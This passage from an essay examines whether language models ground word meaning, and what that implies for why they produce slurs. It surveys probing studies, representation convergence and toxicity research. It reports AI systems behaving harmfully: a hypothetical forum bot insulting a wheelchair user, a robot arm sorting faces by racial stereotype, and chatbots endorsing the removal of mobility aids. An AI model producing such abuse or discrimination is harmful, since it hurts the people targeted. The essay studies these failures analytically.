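On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning consists largely in its relations to other concepts. The equation *f* = *m* · *a* is another example, since it relates force, mass and acceleration without defining each one separately. Most people who use the equation couldn't say what mass ultimately is, but it still means something to them.

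Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model could learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces those movements. Mathematicians have shown that a record of a single quantity over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a system with several dimensions. These analogies show only that a seemingly poor record can contain a lot of information. Whether a given model has extracted it depends on how the model's internal states relate to each other, which nobody can determine from its training data or design. In 2022 Piantadosi and Hill thought the evidence was promising but partial.

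A set of concepts can fit together perfectly and still not fit the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of concepts, and ask what makes one of them about our world. The Twin Earth thought experiment raises the same problem, since people on the two planets draw the same inferences about "water" while talking about different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that they never excluded reference. They treat it as one optional part of a word's role and accept that the octopus lacks some parts, such as what a coconut looks like. This makes their claim easier to defend, but they concede to Bender and Koller that something is missing.

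For offensive text, reference may matter less than the relations between words. If a slur and the neutral name for the same group share a referent, reference doesn't distinguish them, but their relations to other words are very different. People write about slurs in connection with contempt, fights, suspensions and apologies, while the neutral name appears in articles about hospitals, housing and sport. A text-only model can learn this difference. It can also learn the associations of the slur's written form, to which Lepore attributes the offence.

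However, learning a slur's role gives a model no reason to avoid the word, because the contempt it expresses is part of what makes it fit a contemptuous reply. And if Bryson is right, the more fully a model learns what a group's ordinary name means, the more it also learns of people's prejudices about the group.

### Giving internal states a job

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can have the reference that conceptual roles don't supply. They rely on teleosemantics, a family of theories that use an internal state's function to explain what it represents. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) attacks their argument but illustrates the theory with frogs. When a fly crosses a frog's field of vision, certain cells in the frog's eye fire and its tongue shoots out. Frogs whose cells responded reliably to flies ate and had offspring, while frogs whose cells responded to shadows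 went hungry. The cells' function is therefore to detect flies, and firing at a pellet is a mistake.

The theory sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke doesn't meet the second condition, so smoke without fire isn't an error.

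Text gives models the information only indirectly, but Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that people depend on indirect sources too. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people can think about it because they have read or heard about it. A model that learned about uranium from the same books got its information in the same way.

The function can come from post-training. If raters prefer true answers, training strengthens internal states that help a model give them, and those states help because they carry information about the world. The states then have the function of tracking the world, and a false answer is a failure of that function. In a 2026 post about the finished paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this their most straightforward argument. They are more tentative about text prediction alone, which they think may be enough in tightly constrained domains such as board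 games. Their theory therefore supports reference much more strongly in an assistant than in a base model, and the strict grounding argument is about base models.

They also deny that images or a body would settle what a model's states are about. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a model trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. Such a model would connect the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking. But it would still only be predicting recordings of other people's contact with the world, so the question would remain.

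### A map of Earth on Mars

Cojocariu accepts that training selects some internal states over others, and asks what it selects them for. The frog has to cope with the same world that its cells represent, whereas a language model has to produce text that satisfies people. Raters know about the world, but the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. On this account, the model's connection to the world comes entirely from the raters.

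Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their language soon changes. "Outside" comes to mean a place where people die without a suit, and storms bring dust instead of rain. The model still suggests that a tired settler step outside for fresh air. It will stop only when its training data includes text by people who have lived on Mars. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to another planet.

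The example shows how a model can become outdated, but it exaggerates how hard the model would be to correct. The settlers could rate its bad suggestions on the first day, without waiting for a new literature. A current assistant would presumably also drop the advice once a user mentioned being on Mars, because its training text includes a good deal about the Martian atmosphere. Cojocariu could answer that this correction also comes from people who know better, which is true, but so does most people's knowledge of uranium. The stronger part of the objection is that people also have plenty of direct contact with other things, while a text-only model has none. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call complete dependence on other people a substantial difference from the biological case.

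Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé take a similar position in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent the Symbol Grounding Problem* (December 2025). They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them, to compare how people and models arrive at statements that are true or false of the world. They conclude that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. On this view, models can use words productively because people have already connected those words to things.

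For offensive text, it matters which norms the raters apply. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their argument on truthfulness but mention that developers also train for harmlessness. By the same reasoning, if training strengthens an internal state because it carries information about what raters find harmful, that state acquires the function of tracking harm. The model would then have something like the estimate of hurt that Dana's neighbour Tom used when he decided against the slur. A base model would lack this estimate, and so could a model trained only for truthfulness, even if its words referred very well to disabled people.

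A model that borrows the connection depends on the people it borrows from. Raters who have never heard a particular insult for wheelchair users won't mark it down. People also coin new insults, and groups reclaim old ones, so a model may treat a harmless word as abuse or miss abuse that everyone in Dana's town would recognise. The Mars settlers have the same problems on a larger scale. A missing connection therefore helps explain some offensive output, but only where the text and ratings no longer reflect how the model's readers use words.

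### Photocopied slurs and invented nicknames

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald examine whether models need intentions of their own. They begin by defending bibliotechnism, the view that a language model is a technology for passing on what people have written, like a library or a printing press, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions.

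A photocopier has no intentions either, yet the name "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to Shakespeare. It would still refer to him if the wind had blown the page into a faulty machine and nobody had meant to copy it. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning, because the copy gets its meaning from a page that a person wrote.

The obvious difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The name comes from one human text and the sentence structure from another, and the program reliably preserves that structure. A program that picks single words at random might very rarely produce a sensible sentence, but only by chance. Lederman and Mahowald suggest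 that modern models can pass on meaning if they are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it by the conventions of English.

If this is right, the slur in the reply to Dana has the meaning that forum users gave it. The model can pass on their contempt without having any of its own, just as a photocopier can reproduce a hateful leaflet.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they defended. Models can invent a name and use it for something new. The name can't have got its referent from the training data, because nobody there used it for that thing. Suppose the bot on Dana's forum starts calling her "Rampzilla" and everyone in the thread knows who it means. No forum user gave the nickname that referent. It's natural to say that the bot intended the name for Dana, but bibliotechnism doesn't allow that.

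The problem would disappear if models had intentions. Lederman and Mahowald point to interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. The theory doesn't require the system to be conscious or intelligent. A defender of bibliotechnism might still answer that the nickname refers to Dana because readers take it that way. That answer fits the forum case fairly well, since the thread's readers are people.

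If interpretationism is true, whether a model means its insults depends partly on patterns in its behaviour. A bot might count as hostile to wheelchair users if it kept insulting them in new ways and was friendly to everyone else, but it would not count as hostile if it wrote a slur one time in 50 and sympathised with Dana the other 49 times.

### The argument that outputs mean nothing

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models Are Meaningless* (2025), Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye deny that models' outputs have literal meaning. Their central argument is that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the suggestions that deference to a community or conceptual roles could replace these intentions, but they accept that people can still learn true things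 from what models write.

The photocopier is a problem for their first premise because it intends nothing, yet its copies mean what the originals mean. They could reply that each copy gets its meaning from the author's intention. But then they need to explain why a model's sentence doesn't get its meaning in a similar way from the intentions of the many people who wrote the training text. Lederman and Mahowald's name-swapping program suggests there is no sharp line between the photocopier and the model.

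Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't explain why models write offensive text. If the slur to Dana is meaningless because the model has no intentions, so is the birthday greeting it wrote to someone else a minute later. Since the model lacked intentions in both cases, the difference between the replies has to come from something else, such as the posts the model was answering.

Nor would the argument make the slur harmless, since a slur can hurt people even when nobody meant it.

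### Predicting who is writing

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) asks whether models learn to represent the intentions of the people who wrote their training text. It is easier to show that models represent these intentions than that they have their own, and these representations bear more directly on what models write.

In Andreas's simplified picture, people have beliefs *B* and desires *D*, from which they form an intention *I* to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance *U*. The training text shows only the utterances. Their overall distribution is

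p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I)

where the sum runs over all combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions. A language model is trained to match p(U). If a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a good prediction of the next words requires some idea of what else a person with that odd belief would believe. Representing the author is therefore a way to predict the text.

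Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article came from a single author and contained ten statements. Andreas trained a small text-only network on 10,000 articles without author labels.

The network's output as a whole contradicted itself, but most single articles didn't. About 31% of articles fitted the first kind of author and 33% the second, leaving 36% that only the third kind could have written. A probe, a simple test of whether a property can be read from a model's internal states, identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of its output fitted that author's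 beliefs.

The network recovered a hidden fact about authors, which is modest evidence against Bender and Koller's claim that it is hopeless to reconstruct intents from form alone. The evidence is modest because an author in this world is only a list of statements, so the hidden fact was very close to the text itself. Real authors have purposes they may never write down.

Andreas therefore adds cases from ordinary language. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. It developed a single unit that indicated with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer was pleased, although the star ratings weren't in its training data. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. In another study, language models answered trick questions truthfully about 38% of the time with a standard prompt.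 The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

The models Andreas discusses also fail to represent an author consistently. One wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, and then that her mother always made it for her as a child, which no person with coherent beliefs would write. Newer models make such mistakes less often, but Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial representations of authors. Andreas answers "Clearly not" to the question of whether the encyclopedia network as a whole was an agent with communicative intent.

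Baggio and Murphy object that modelling an intention is different from having one. They are right, but the difference matters much less to what a model writes than to whether it means it. A novelist can write convincing abuse for a bigoted character without sharing the character's views, and a model that represents a hateful author may likewise continue in that author's voice.

A calculation shows how this could happen on Dana's forum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten replies to complaints like hers comes from a hostile poster, that hostile posters use the slur one time in five, and that nobody else uses it. Before the model has written anything, the chance of a slur is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Now suppose the sampling procedure happens to open the reply with "Boo hoo". If 30% of hostile replies begin that way and only 1% of the others do, the probability that a hostile person is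 writing rises to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.77

and the chance of the slur rises with it, to about 15%. The model had no view of Dana at the start. It drew a mocking phrase partly by chance, and from then on a hostile author was the best explanation of its own words.

On this account, better knowledge of authors can make a model worse. This fits the finding that larger models in the Gopher family matched a prompt's tone more closely. Andreas warns that people can prompt models to simulate users with malign intentions, and that better control over a model's goals could make this easier.

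## Whether models represent referents, and what images and bodies add

Andreas could tell from a small network's internal state which kind of author had written an article. Other researchers have looked for representations of colours, directions and the positions of cities in text-only models. The better such models represent these things, the harder it is to attribute what they write to ignorance of referents.

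### What a probe can and cannot show

When a language model processes the words "Los Angeles", each of its layers produces a vector of several thousand numbers. A probe is a small program that learns to predict some property of the input from these vectors. To test for location, researchers run thousands of place names through the model, save the vectors and fit a formula such as

ŷ = W h

where h is the vector for a place, ŷ is the predicted latitude and longitude, and W is a table of weights. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that give the smallest errors on places with known coordinates, usually with a penalty for very large weights. The researchers then try the same weights on places the probe has not seen. If the predictions are good, the vectors contain information about location.

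The model may not use that information, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, warns that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found an example in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the vectors for the objects, but replacing those vectors no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although a probe could recover little about the count.

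The probe may also learn part of the task itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses one safeguard, a control task that a probe can solve only by memorising, such as predicting labels assigned to words at random. If the probe does almost as well on random labels as on real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. Another safeguard is to run the same probe on something simpler, such as older word vectors, to see whether the large model adds anything.

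Findings that a model represents and uses a property may not show that it refers to anything, because theories of reference disagree about what else reference requires. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks such findings support only a derivative form of reference, which models get from human language.

### Colour, direction and place

Colour is a natural first test because people learn about it by looking. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compares the vectors that text-only models produce for colour words with the positions of colour chips in CIELAB, a colour space where distance reflects how different two colours look.

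Representational similarity analysis compares two such spaces by listing the distances between every pair of colours in each and checking how well the lists agree. The score rises if, for example, red is closer to orange than to blue in both spaces. Abdou and colleagues found a significant match, closer for warm colours than for cool ones. They suspect this difference is partly because people use some colour words in fixed phrases more often than others. Piantadosi and Hill cite the result as evidence that text can teach the relations between concepts.

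Even if the relations between colour words match the relations between colours, that doesn't show which word goes with which colour, just as a map turned upside down still has all the distances right. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, therefore asked whether a text-only model could work out the correct pairing from a few examples.

They described small worlds to GPT-2 and GPT-3 as grids of zeros with a single 1. If the 1 was in the top right corner, the answer was "northeast". The prompt gave 20 such examples and then a new grid, often of a different size. In a harder version, the examples left out some of the words, so they might cover north and east when the correct answer was south or west. For colours, the model had to name a colour from the three numbers computers use to specify it.

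Since the models' training data might have included similar grids from the web, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. They compare this to being lost in the woods with someone who points east and calls it north. Because you know how the directions relate, you could infer that this person would call west south. A model that has learned these relations should do as well in a rotated world as in the true one, and badly in a scrambled world where the names are assigned at random. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right.

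| Test | True world | Rotated | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up and so on, in new grids | 45% | 44% | 16% |
| Compass directions, in new grids | 43% | 46% | 18% |
| Left, right and so on, words not in the examples | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions not in the examples | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours not in the examples | 23% | 21% | 11% |

Rotation made almost no difference to GPT-3's results, so it was not simply recalling grids. It still gave more wrong answers than right ones, but for left-out directions the correct word was among its top three answers at least 60% of the time. The GPT-2 models did no better on directions than random guessing. These models are old, and their scores are useful now only as early evidence that text can supply the structure.

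The grids are also text, so GPT-3 linked words to descriptions of positions rather than to the positions themselves. Still, the result weakens one part of the octopus story. Bender and Koller's octopus could not pick out a coconut from several objects, but it had no labelled examples. If someone had shown it a few objects and named them, it might have worked out some of the rest from what it had learned about how the words relate.

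The best-known study of this kind, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), tested whether Llama-2, a family of text-only base models from Meta, represents where places are. Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names through the models. A linear probe on the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places left out of the probe's training. The result was 84% for the death years of historical figures, but only 36% for the coordinates of places within New York City, most of which are obscure.

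Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could get a high score by learning the geography itself, even if the model has no map. If the model stored only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where the countries are from its training examples and put every French town in the middle of France.

To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. A town's error was the share of places that the probe put closer to the town's true position than it put the town itself, so random guessing scores 50%. For the largest model, leaving the country out raised the error from 7% to 16%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right spot. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, because it could also have stored larger regions that cross borders.

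"Language Models Represent Space and Time" gives evidence that a model uses its representation of time. A single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model tracked when songs, films and books came out. Holding that unit at different values changed the decade the model predicted when it completed a sentence saying that a famous work "was written in 19".

Two papers from 2026 explain where such maps come from. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used older word vectors like GloVe's. In these vectors, a place name's closeness to a single ordinary word often correlated with the place's coordinates, by up to 0.45. For example, places whose names were closer to "dengue" or "mozambican" tended to be farther south. A probe can estimate coordinates by combining hundreds of such words, though none of them gives a coordinate itself.

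Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied why the vectors for the twelve months form a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and Karkada and colleagues proved that this regularity produces the circle in word-vector models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable that affects many words at once. The season, for instance, affects whether people write about snow or harvests, so the words that appear near a month reflect its place in the year.

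These papers are a good reason not to treat a successful probe as proof that a model has an elaborate internal simulation of the world, but they are a much weaker objection to the claim that text carries information about referents. If word statistics alone put Mozambique south of Belgium, a learner with access only to form can learn the two countries' relative positions, whatever one calls that learning.

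### Which parts of a concept text can teach

Where places are and how colours relate to each other are only a small part of what people know about things. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) covered far more of that knowledge in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,400 English words.

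The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how good or bad, how exciting and how concrete they were. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. For "flower", the questions would include how exciting the word is, how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and how much by moving one's torso.

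Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained on text alone, whereas GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. A model kept replying that it had no body, so the team made one change to the instructions, asking how much "human beings" experience each thing.

Three of the Glasgow scales concern emotion and matter most for offensive words:

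- **Valence** is how good or bad the thing is.
- **Arousal** is how excited or calm the word makes people feel.
- **Dominance** is how much in control the word makes people feel.

The team averaged four rounds of each model's ratings and correlated them with the average human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and people ranked all the words in the same order. GPT-3.5, without images, reached 0.90 for valence, 0.64 for arousal and 0.62 for dominance. On all three scales, its ratings were closer to an individual person's than two people's ratings typically were to each other. This is not very remarkable, because a model trained on millions of writers probably gives something like an average opinion, which is usually closer to each person's opinion than people's opinions are to one another.

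The models did much worse on the senses and movement than on the Glasgow scales. Xu and colleagues counted the comparisons that gave no credible evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. They found 16 out of 28 on the Glasgow scales, but only 4 out of 24 for the senses and 2 out of 20 for movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and movement cases, and the two text-only models had none.

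The pattern is evidence against a simple version of the grounding argument. A slur for disabled people and the neutral name for them differ mainly in how bad the word is and how it makes people feel, not in smell or torso movement. The models learned those emotional differences best from text. So when a text-only model repeats a slur, the reason is probably not that text gave it no information that the word is unpleasant.

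But the study is weakest on offensive words. Xu and colleagues left out cases where a model refused to rate a word or replied that the word was unknown, and they report that these were typically words that might break the companies' content policies. Slurs were presumably among the words most likely to be left out, so the high score for valence may mostly reflect inoffensive words like "flower" and "funeral".

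The human averages also hide differences between people. The Glasgow raters came from the university community and were about 22 years old on average, and about 33 of them rated each word. A model that matches their average has learned how a Glasgow student feels about a word for wheelchair users, which may not be how Dana feels about it. The hurt in the formula for Dana's neighbour Tom depends on who is listening, and a single rating for each word can't capture that.

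All four models had been through post-training, which may have taught them something about how people feel. Xu and colleagues think the effect is small because developers limit how far post-training can move a model from its original state, but they admit they can't check this with closed models. The results for arousal are less secure than those for valence. On a second set of human ratings, GPT-3.5's correlation for arousal fell from 0.64 to 0.47 and Gemini's fell from 0.66 to 0.15, while both models' correlations for valence stayed above 0.8.

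The models may also have memorised the answers, since both collections came out before the tests. But memorisation would not explain why the models did well on the Glasgow scales and badly on the Lancaster ones.

To estimate what images add, the team compared GPT-4 with the text-only GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. The models with images improved most on the scales closely related to vision, such as how easy a thing is to picture. How closely a scale relates to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 scales for the OpenAI models, and 26% for Google's. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its images, so this is only an association. Scores on the emotional scales hardly improved. GPT-4 scored 0.93 for valence, 0.64 for arousal and 0.63 for dominance, almost the same as GPT-3.5.

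It is also unclear whether a model needs a body to learn what it lacks. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved models' own ratings of sensory and bodily experience. Those models got the missing knowledge, or at least the ability to report it, from people's numerical ratings. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, ask how much sensory experience language already contains. The more it contains, the harder it is to distinguish learning through text from learning through the senses.

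### Do text and image models end up with the same map?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on one shared representation of the world as they grow larger and train on more data, whether they learn from text, pictures or sound. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, a strong enough text-only model will represent a wheelchair in much the same way as a model trained on photographs.

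Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, explain the original test and then argue that it shows much less than people have taken it to show. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. An image model gave each picture a vector, and a language model gave each caption one. For every picture, the team found the ten pictures with the closest vectors, and for its caption the ten closest captions. The score is the share of these neighbours that match:

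s = |N_image ∩ N_text| / k

with k = 10. If the picture of a wheelchair and its caption have three neighbours in common, the score is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models agreed better with image models.

When Koepke and colleagues ran the test on one pair of models, the average score was 0.135. This means the models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average, compared with about a tenth of a neighbour by chance. But a collection of 1,024 pictures is sparse. It may contain only a few vehicles besides the car in a given photograph, so both models place those nearest to it because there is nothing closer.

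With 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. The image model could now find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car, and both choices were reasonable. The test itself still worked, since pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood at 1% of all the pictures, so that it grew with the collection, agreement between text and images held steady. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement, but the benefit levelled off between 100 and 250 words. The upward trend in agreement did not continue for recent language models when Koepke and colleagues measured the models' strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

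Other critics disagree about which evidence of convergence holds up. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected similarity scores because larger networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to convergence. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards overall similarity then largely disappeared, but models still increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods also covered about 1% of the collection, so they reflect the same broad categories.

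Much of the dispute is about how strict the test should be. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis claims one of the strongest kinds of agreement, while the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, one of the weakest. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) expect the mismatch between image and text representations to remain however large the models become, because pictures and text contain different information.

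The hypothesis also has support from *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), which reviews evidence that text, images, sound and even brain recordings share a structure. In one study it discusses, an algorithm matched images to words without any paired examples, using only the relations within each set. It classified 51% of pictures correctly in a standard test with ten categories, where guessing would get 10%. Ramidi and Scharp nevertheless reject the Platonic reading. People on Earth produced all the data, so the shared structure may come from human brains or from conditions on Earth.

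*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds evidence that doesn't depend on a probe or on counting neighbours. For each word, the researchers found the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They took such a vector from a text-only model, rotated it to fit a vision-language model, and added it to that model's internal representation of one region of a picture. The vision-language model then reported a different object in that region only, so a vector learned from text alone had worked as if it were something seen. This is impressive, although vision-language models usually contain a language model, which may make the transfer easier.

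For offensive words, the broad categories on which both sides agree are probably enough. A model doesn't need to know which wheelchairs look alike from the side to connect a slur with wheelchair users. Complete convergence would not help much in distinguishing the slur from the neutral name, because a photograph of Dana fits both equally well. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that two models can have the same internal structure without that determining what the structure is about.

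### Offensive output from models that see

The cleanest way to test whether perception reduces offensive output would be to train two copies of a model on identical text, including captions, but show the pictures to only one. Researchers could then compare the copies' toxicity scores on the same prompts. In all the better-known studies, the models also differ in some other way.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, by Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), comes closest to comparing a model before and after it learns to use images. Developers often build a vision-language model by taking a chatbot that has already had post-training and training it further on pictures with questions and answers. Zong and colleagues found that this could undo some of the chatbot's safety training, and they attributed part of the problem to harmful material in the new training data. Because the data changed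 at the same time as the models learned to use images, the worse behavior doesn't show that images make a model more offensive, only that any benefit from them was too small to offset the other changes. The study covered harmful requests in general, not just insults.

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023) measured toxic output more directly in *ToViLaG*. They collected about 32,000 text-image pairs in which the text, the image or both were toxic, as well as 1,000 harmless-looking prompts that tend to provoke toxic output. They tested a range of models that turn images into text or text into images. Some were more toxic than the team had expected, and some picked up toxicity from bad training data more easily than others. The models differed in both design and training data, so the study can't separate the effect of images from that of data. But it does show that training on images isn't enough to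 prevent toxic output.

Pictures on the web also come with captions that people wrote. In 2021 Abeba Birhane and two colleagues examined LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million images with text, and found racist slurs and pornography in it. A model trained on images captioned with slurs learns to connect those words with photographs of the people they target. This is literally referential grounding, but there is no reason to expect it to make the model use the slurs less.

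Robots can also act on the things that words refer to. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt, Agnew and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, to connect commands with what its camera saw. They put photographs of faces on blocks and gave the robot commands such as to pack the criminal into a box. A face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal, so the robot should have done nothing. Instead, it picked up blocks with Black men's faces about 10% more often than blocks with white men's.

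The robot could find a block and move it, which is the kind of connection between words and things that Marcus and Murphy credit Siri with having. It had still picked up a prejudice, most likely from CLIP's training data. But the study is a poor test of whether a body helps, because the robot had not learned anything about people through its body, and the team did not compare it with a similar system trained on other data.

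In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots how a robot should treat people. The chatbots labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". They also accepted instructions for a robot to take away people's mobility aids, which would do those people more harm than a slur on a forum. The tests used only text and did not change the models' training data, so they show what could go wrong if someone connected such a chatbot to a robot. The study does not address whether a robot would behave better after years of living among people who use wheelchairs and who object when it grabs one.

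## Whether models represent that words offend

A model that has never seen a wheelchair could still represent that a word is a slur, that it targets people who use wheelchairs, and that it tends to start fights. Dana's neighbour Tom relied on this kind of information when he decided not to say the slur. If text-only models also have it, a lack of it can't explain why they produce offensive text.

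### Asking the model

The simplest test is to show a model a text and ask. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) gave GPT-2 and another text-only model, T5, a passage followed by a question, such as whether the text above contained rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. They then compared the probabilities that the next word would be "Yes" or "No":

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

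Schick and colleagues tested what they called self-diagnosis by asking language models whether a passage was offensive and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the two, so if "Yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "No" 0.01, the score is 0.75 and the passage counts as offensive. The smallest GPT-2 did little better than guessing, but the largest agreed with the Perspective classifier about 73% of the time, and the largest T5 about 87%. The passages were easy to classify because they all had very high or very low Perspective scores. The labels also came from Perspective, not from people. Still, GPT-2 had no post-training, so it learned the distinction just by predicting text.

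The team then used this ability to restrain the same models. Before each new word they ran the model twice, once normally and once with a line at the start announcing that the text contained rude language. A word that becomes more probable after that announcement is probably part of what makes text rude. If Δ is a word's normal probability minus its probability after the announcement, they multiplied the normal probability of every word with a negative Δ by

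exp(λΔ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slur has a probability of 0.02 in a reply to Dana and 0.12 after the announcement, so Δ is −0.10. With λ set to 50, the slur drops from one reply in 50 to about one in 7,000. The drop is the same as in Tom's case, and the formula is nearly the same. On the prompts most likely to produce toxic text, the method cut toxic continuations by about a quarter at its mildest setting and about half at its strongest.

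The estimate of what is rude came from GPT-2 itself, but sampling did not use it until the researchers supplied a λ. This estimate is cruder than Tom's because it reflects which words generally go with rude text and includes nothing about what would hurt Dana.

Later the same year, Rae and colleagues asked Gopher and smaller models in the same family almost the same question. They showed each model up to 20 labelled comments as examples and then tested it on 10,000 new ones. They measured the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. Gopher reached about 0.76, and the smallest models got around 0.5 or lower. Even Gopher did much worse than classifiers built to detect toxic comments. It also tended to mark harmless comments about Muslims as toxic and to miss toxic comments about atheists.

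The larger models matched the tone of toxic prompts more closely and were also better at recognising toxic comments. If models wrote abuse because they couldn't recognise it, the larger models should have written less of it.

More recent models have faced harder tests. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses 540,000 tweets posted on a single day in 2022 and labelled by native speakers. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, could find most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many that weren't hateful.

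Even a model that recognizes hate well can produce such a result when hate is rare, and only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. Suppose a model catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 tweets, it would correctly flag 261 and wrongly flag about 1,994, so nearly nine in ten flagged tweets would not be hateful. The boundary is also hard to draw. The older classifiers in the study often flagged profane or aggressive tweets that didn't target a protected group, and the human annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Still, the same classifiers ranked half of all hateful tweets in their top 3.2%. The study is discouraging for anyone who wants to moderate a platform without human reviewers, but it is weak evidence that current models fail to represent hate.

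### Using a slur and mentioning it

Suppose a friend of Dana's tells the bot that it is disgusting to call someone that, and repeats the slur to make clear which word she means. She has mentioned the word without using it on anyone. Philosophers usually illustrate the distinction between use and mention with harmless words. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while a sentence that counts the letters in "bananas" mentions it.

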